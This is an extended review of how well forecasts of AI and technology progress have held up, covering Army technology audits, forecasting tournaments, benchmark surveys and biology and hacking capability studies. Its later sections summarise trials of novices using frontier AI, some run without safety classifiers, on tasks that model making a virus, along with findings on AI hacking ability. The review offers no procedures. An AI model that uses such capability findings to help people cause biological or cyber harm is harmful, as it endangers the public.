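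Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, offer a related explanation. *STAR 21* assessed scientific disciplines separately, but many large advances come from several disciplines developing together. One of their examples is biosensors, which combine biological molecules with electronic or optical devices and drew on protein chemistry, nanotechnology and computing. However, *STAR 21* got biosensors about right, so separate panels can sometimes foresee such advances.

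The Army forecast drew on computer experts, since one of its eight technology groups covered computer science. It predicted an "information explosion" in general terms, but not the form it would take or how many ordinary people would take part. A panel with more outsiders might have done better, but the example doesn't show that it would have.

The National Research Council committee recommended a permanent, open forecasting system that would invite people from many countries, ages and professions to contribute and look for weak early signs of change. It also suggested "red teams," groups that play an adversary. These ideas are reasonable, but the committee didn't test them in its report. Its sponsors, two US defense offices, had already commissioned a system, called X2 and later Signtific, and hadn't asked the committee to build one. According to the National Research Council, Signtific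 had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis.

A follow-up report from the National Academies argues that useful information existed before past surprises, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor, and might have prevented them if people had acted on it. These examples don't show how useful similar information would be in advance, because that also depends on how often equally worrying signs led to nothing. An open forecasting system would probably list more technologies than a conventional panel, so a fair test would give both the same number of flags, then check them against a list of important technologies compiled later by people who had seen neither forecast.

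### Which error is more common

Lyons, Chait and Willcox compiled lists that allow a rough count of both errors in *STAR 21*, and they also marked the topics they considered most important to the Army.

| Verdict in 2008 | All topics | Most important topics |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | 9 |
| Progress underestimated | 6 | 5 |
| Progress overestimated | 27 | 8 |
| Wrong | 23 | 3 |
| Missed | 22 | 12 |

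Most of the topics in the "wrong" row had failed or found no use in the Army, so the rows for overestimated and wrong topics together give a rough count of excessive promises. There were 50 excessive promises and 22 misses overall, but 11 and 12 respectively among the most important topics. This suggests that the Army forecast made excessive promises more often than it left topics out, but that the topics it left out were more likely to matter.

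Hindsight probably exaggerates that contrast. Lyons and colleagues chose the most important topics after the outcomes were known, when failed technologies were unlikely to look important. The scientists were also more likely to remember a major omission than a minor one. Three of the 12 important misses were problems, such as information overload on the battlefield, rather than new technologies.

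The lists also give a rough sensitivity. If the topics that *STAR 21* got about right or underestimated count as flagged, it flagged 34 of the 56 developments that arrived, or 61 percent. Among the most important ones, it flagged 14 of 26, or 54 percent. That difference is far too small to show that the forecasters were worse at foreseeing important developments than minor ones.

The other audits give good evidence that forecasters often promise too much, especially outside computing. It is much harder to tell whether they do this more often than they leave things out, because the number of excessive promises can't exceed the number of predictions, while the number of omissions depends on how hard someone looks for them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the ideal study as a series of experiments that test several forecasting methods on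 many new long-range forecasts, which would take at least ten years. Even that study would count only excessive promises and wrong dates unless someone also compiled an independent list of what had become important.

The counts also depend on when someone makes them. The scientists interviewed for the 2008 review put neural networks on both the "overestimated" list and the "wrong" list. That may have been a fair verdict on a forecast that looked about 15 years ahead, but neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI models.

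## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks

Contests on AI progress avoid some weaknesses of the technology audits, because forecasters usually state probabilities and the organizers decide beforehand how to settle each question. Most questions are about benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as several hundred math problems with known answers, that is scored by a fixed rule. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Forecasters typically predict the highest score that any model will have reached by a certain date.

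A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each part of a range of possible scores. Once the result is known, its percentile is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below it. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results spread evenly across the percentiles, with half above the 50th and a tenth above the 90th. If results keep landing above the 90th percentile, the forecasts were too low.

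Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned an early contest of this kind in 2021. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be 12.7 percent in mid-2022, but it was 50.3 percent. Some forecasts for the following year were good. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Forecasters on Hypermind, which hosted the original contest, again greatly underestimated the MMLU score.

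### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

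| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' average of 9.7 percent suggests that their forecasts were probably too low, while the experts may have been somewhat unlucky. This assumes that each figure is the probability of a result at least as good as the real one. For a well-calibrated forecaster, such probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance that four unrelated ones add up to *s* or less is *s*⁴/24 when *s* is below 1. The superforecasters' four add up to 0.389, and a total that low would occur about once in 1,000 contests if the questions were unrelated. The experts' add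 up to 0.985, which would occur about once in 25. However, the questions are related, because one advance in language models can raise every score. If the outcomes always moved together, the odds would be about one in 10 for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing sooner about Minerva, a possibility Steinhardt notes. This model raised the record on MATH from 7 to 50 percent in July 2022, while the tournament's initial stage was under way. In that stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the score would exceed 55 percent in 2024.

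The experts flagged the Olympiad gold medal at a cutoff of 5 percent but dismissed it at 50 percent. The superforecasters dismissed it at both cutoffs.

### The same forecasters on climate technology

On the tournament's climate questions, forecasters instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

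The forecasts were too low for AI and too high for climate technology, so general pessimism about new technology can't explain both sets of errors. In both fields, the superforecasters did expect less progress than the experts, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate. Forecasters may have expected both technologies to advance at a fairly ordinary pace, when AI moved unusually fast and these climate technologies unusually slowly. Shrinkage, the pull toward the average in sound forecasts, would produce the same pattern. Two fields are too few to tell whether the forecasters pulled their estimates too far toward the average.

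Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on those. The no-change rule has the same weakness as the always-no rule. It scored well overall, but on the AI benchmarks it would have been further off than the forecasters, because it would have predicted no improvement.

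The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which suggests that much of the individual error was random. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the experts' lead on AI didn't extend to the other subjects.

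People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Sempere (2023) had already warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 forecasters discussed earlier made their predictions for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. They were far from pessimistic about AI progress, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives Epoch AI's fuller comparison of their median forecasts with the results.

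| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
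| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were too high on two of the seven questions, close on two and clearly too low on three. The overall median for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, partly because it combined errors in opposite directions. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards.

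On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts. The final score came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the result, and between 35 and 40 percent of them gave usable ones. About 86 percent of those ranges contained the result for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, compared with 77 percent for FrontierMath, 70 percent for Cybench and only 58 percent for revenue. So most people who gave a range for Cybench had allowed for a score as high as 82, though the median forecast was 20 points lower.

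Based on respondents' explanations, Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the low Cybench forecast. Some respondents thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might invite scrutiny. If the second reason were the main one, respondents would have misjudged disclosure rather than ability. But the median respondent also gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, which would invite scrutiny too. The first reason therefore seems more likely to have mattered.

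OpenAI did raise that rating, from low to medium. It also raised its rating for model autonomy, which the median respondent gave a 65 percent chance of rising, and its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating, which the median respondent gave 30 percent. The three probabilities have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time. Three questions are very little evidence, though. If the ratings were independent and the probabilities correct, all three would have risen about 12 percent of the time.

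In their written explanations, many respondents doubted that models could meaningfully help people with basic training create biological weapons, but OpenAI's rating implied that they could. Specialists made a similar error in their forecasts about virology tests and laboratory work.

The revenue forecast may have been too low partly because its starting figure was out of date. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion. If people forecast by multiplying the starting figure, its age explains about 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest came from growth of 4.8 times in a year, which few of them expected. There is less evidence that respondents confused annualized revenue, which multiplies a recent month or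 quarter up to a full year, with the total for 2025. Of 33 written explanations, nine explicitly used annualized revenue and only two clearly used the full-year total.

Respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. They may have assumed that other people would come to share their own worries. Epoch AI adds that many probably chose a round number such as 1 or 2 percent without much thought.

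### The record in 2026

Some forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low well before the year was over. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

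Many of those forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of the panel, predicting a top FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The top score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

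Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it made many forecasts wrong together because they all depended on which trend continued. Second, Todd made the mistake of not fully appreciating that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. Someone who expects equal gains in percentage points will forecast too low whenever a benchmark starts near zero.

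*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, overestimated the pace of progress. In early 2026, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

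A 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones also did well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only one result had fallen outside their 90 percent ranges, because they overestimated progress on the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had not yet beaten people. The article is less favorable about a 2022 follow-up survey.

In LEAP's forecasts of task length, some experts expected progress to slow abruptly. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster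 predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and going from 3.4 to 8 hours each take about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' median forecasts implied about eight months for the first step and three to four years for the second. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, a much milder slowdown. They expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of 2022.

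### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of them. The median expert answered 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

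Panelists who gave low probabilities often pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9 percent by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. The median forecasts almost match these figures, which implies that even if AI helped with every solution, it would barely speed up this kind of mathematics before 2030.

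On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two Lean organizations endorsed the proof the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

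One solution would have been weak evidence against the panel's forecast, since events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. Two within about 14 months are much stronger evidence that the forecast was too low. But part of the low probability may have come from the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities said this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, so their answers can't be read simply as judgments about what AI could do.

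Other forecasts were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct extreme forecast is weak evidence of Schmidt's judgment without the rest of his record.

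Someone considered the possibility important enough to ask about, and a quarter of the experts gave it at least an even chance of happening by 2030. The panel's error was mainly about timing.

### Problems with measuring progress

A benchmark can exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader points out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems. The previous leaders had each solved one, and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low under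 the contest's rules, but five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 12 to 62 percent, so the result is a poor guide to how much ability had improved.

Changing a benchmark can change how fast progress appears to be. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both an old and a new version of its task-length test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who correctly expected a fourfold rise on the old version would therefore look too cautious on the new one, where the rise would be about 5.3 times. The 1.2 estimate is rough because it comes from only seven models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to 1.4.

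Costa argues more broadly that the public data are too sparse and depend too much on a few sources. In a sample of 62 AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR task length. Anyone who forecasts ability from computing power must rely mainly on those seven. METR also supplied 73 percent of the quantitative results in the sample. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so these figures don't describe the whole field, but results from one testing program can share the same errors.

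*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that further progress hardly registers. Saturation limits how large an underestimate can appear, because a forecast of 90 percent can be at most 10 points too low, however much the models improve. The paper also lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

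The contests also contain fewer independent tests than questions. Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability, so five underestimates in one year may amount to a single surprise. This correlation also makes it risky to identify good forecasters from one period. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that when many questions depend on one event, someone can top a ranking by betting everything on one outcome. A person who assumed very fast AI progress on every question would have done well in 2026 whether or not they had good reasons.

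### Who chose the questions

These contests are a poor test of whether people overlook important advances, because the organizers choose which abilities to ask about. A forecaster who would never have thought of hacking as an important AI ability is still asked about Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The contests also seldom include abilities that nobody expected to matter, so they can't show how often such abilities turned out to be important.

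The choice of questions may also affect which errors appear. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that forecasting platforms favor topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. If interest follows rapid recent progress, contests will contain many fast-moving benchmarks and few abilities that stalled. Choosing important topics doesn't by itself guarantee underestimates, since the organizers also chose the 2022 climate questions for their importance, and those forecasts proved too high.

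The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) comes closer to testing both errors. In January 2026 it named two tasks in each of five areas, and forecast that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing one by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing the other. It scored the forecasts in August with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
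|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a newer strategy game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
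| Math | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If the 80 percent tasks count as flagged and the 20 percent tasks as dismissed, AI had done about three of the five flagged tasks and one of the five dismissed ones. The stated probabilities implied five completed tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly, but AI had completed about four. That fits the author's estimate that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, although one task more or fewer would change the result considerably. The only possible miss was in mathematics. The author was thinking mainly of the proofs, but several readers objected that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper.

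The author chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and says that this also makes them easier for AI. Some of the tasks, such as those involving a birthday party or a Pokémon game, may not matter much. The predictions test whether someone can tell which achievements are likely, which is only part of judging which abilities will be important.

Contests include so few questions partly because of cost. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a team of superforecasters charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, so an organizer could cheaply get a probability for every ability on a long list, including those evaluators would normally dismiss. It is still unknown how accurate these systems would be on less traditional questions.

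## Forecasts of biological and cyber capabilities

Most of the benchmarks in those contests measure ordinary skills such as programming and mathematics. To forecast a dangerous capability, someone also has to judge how much a higher test score would help people do harm. In biology, forecasters expected AI to reach a particular test score much later than it did, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

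### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent for a scenario in which AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

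According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, compared OpenAI's o3 model with five teams of virologists, o3 already matched the best team. The comparison used results from April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. AI had probably also reached another level in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

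SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions for the test based on their laboratory experience, and 322 survived peer review and a check that non-experts couldn't answer them by searching the web. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the multiple-choice version, the test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

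Part of the forecasters' error was underestimating what existing models could already do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already did better than the median virologist, but SecureBio discovered this only after building the test. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. Experts are unlikely to notice how good the models have become if they don't use them.

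The forecasters may also have overrated virologists. They had to guess both how quickly AI would improve and how well a top team of virologists would do on an unfamiliar test. Individual virologists did worse than SecureBio had anticipated. If the forecasters assumed that a good team would get most of the questions right, they could have been fairly accurate about AI progress and still predicted a date much too late.

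The experts recognized that the capability would matter, since they said it would multiply the risk by five, but it arrived sooner than they predicted.

Nobody can check the risk estimates themselves so quickly. If the yearly risk stayed at 1.5 percent for a decade, there would still be an 86 percent chance of no such epidemic, compared with 97 percent if the risk were 0.3 percent. Safeguards would make the record even harder to interpret, as they do when officials act on a drug warning. The surveyed experts also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if developers protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

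### A laboratory trial with a smaller effect than forecast

Researchers therefore also measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Seventy-seven people had language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

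The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

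| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecaster | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast of 27 percent for the AI group was clearly too high, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 13 percent. The median forecast for the other group may have missed only by chance, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 percent.

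The trial is less informative about how much AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 to a gain of about 7. That rules out the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts but not the implied ratio of 2.3, so AI could have doubled a small success rate without the trial detecting it.

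Hong and colleagues had also been too optimistic when they planned the trial, assuming that 40.4 percent of the AI group and 18.8 percent of the other group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To get a more precise estimate, they pooled all five tasks after seeing the data. This analysis suggests that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is more likely than none.

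Virologists were the furthest off on how many novices would succeed, but their two median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate about 1.3 times, which is close to the pooled estimate. They may have mainly overestimated novices rather than AI, though 17 people are too few to be confident of this.

The studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a biology test and overestimated how much AI that could pass it would help novices. This pattern rests on one test and one trial, with separate surveys. Forecasters may have made both errors because they overrated people. AI overtakes virologists sooner if they do worse on the test than expected, and its help gets novices less far if they do worse in the laboratory than expected. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the median forecasts also implied that AI would more than double the novices' success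 rate.

The forecasters in the later survey may also have given the virology test less weight, or they may not have known that o3 had already matched the virologists on it. The earlier experts had said that such a result would raise the yearly risk to 1.5 percent. The later group's median estimate for 2028 was only 0.3 percent, even though its definition of an outbreak also included one that caused $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

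### Why test scores and laboratory results can diverge

The virology test presents a problem that an expert has already described in technical terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it, judge the model's answer and carry it out by hand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's scores, says the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability."

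*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) helps show where the benefit of AI gets lost, because it tested novices working only on computers. The 57 participants worked on biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts averaged 22 percent. So novices can get a great deal of help from AI when the task is to answer a question.

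Even then, the novices used only part of what the models could offer. On a test of molecular biology, novices using models scored 25 percent, while models working alone scored 49 percent. The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100 percent sure, their scores averaged about 45 percent.

AI gave no measurable benefit on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because all the participants had received the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's usual benefit on such a task may come from finding the right information. The result is uncertain because some models refused to help and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section. The whole study was also small, and participants knew which group they were in.

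Laboratory work also requires physical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. The Active Site participants seem to have found the same, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single language model.

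The core tasks also formed a chain, like the advances in the theory section that depended on many conditions. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. It fell behind only at the last step of the DNA task, but that was enough to cancel its lead elsewhere. A forecaster who saw AI helping at nearly every step could reasonably have expected more people to finish.

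The participants may also have used AI poorly. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. But people who used AI more were not measurably better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, argues that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. It may therefore underestimate what the model could do once people learn to use it or build tools around it. This is a form of the elicitation problem, and it makes the trial better evidence about beginners in 2025 than about the most a determined person could achieve.

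### What newer models and studies have changed

According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and developers have released many more since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks to see whether better advice might have changed the outcome. They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly, but only 29 then used an approach that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

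Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and cope better with poorly written questions. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but they don't show how much more, because participants who get correct advice at one step might still fail at the next.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also reported stronger effects than the Active Site trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. Writing a plan is more like the computer-based tasks than like doing the laboratory work, so this result doesn't contradict the trial. But AISI also found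 that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is harder to reconcile with a purely reassuring reading of the trial.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection against misuse because the simplest route needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks. The other 71 didn't, so inexperience was still a real obstacle, at least over that period.

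Models still have trouble with practical decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. Short hints improved their answers, which suggests that they often had the knowledge but didn't apply it. Current models may therefore help experts more than novices, who probably couldn't supply such hints. METR calls for trials with experts, but experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success in new research is harder to define.

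Forecasters could now err in the opposite direction. After the forecasters learned the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. In a group of 77, 7 percent is about one more success than in 2025. These forecasts will prove too low if the newer models' better advice carries over to the laboratory.

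### Cyber forecasts that are hard to score

Some early forecasts of hacking ability depend on tests that only one company runs. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) includes commissioned forecasts of when AI would pass tests developed at Google DeepMind. The forecasters gave a better than even chance that, by the end of 2025, an AI system would solve all of the company's capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in finding hidden text by exploiting a security flaw.

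That date has passed, but the question requires a perfect record on this particular set of challenges, so AISI's results on its own challenges are only indirect evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports AISI's finding that no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, which is very fast progress but short of a perfect record.

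AI 2027's *Security Forecast* is difficult to score for a different reason. It projects scores on Cybench, the hacking benchmark on which the AI Digest forecast was 20 points too low. The projections are for the best model inside any company, given ten attempts at each task, and the forecast is that these internal scores will be higher than public ones. A public score could therefore show that the projections were too low, but not that they were too high.

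### Faster progress than the trend implied

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, a measure like the one in METR's task-length test, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one, so a forecast based on the November estimate would have predicted about half as much growth as one based on the February estimate.

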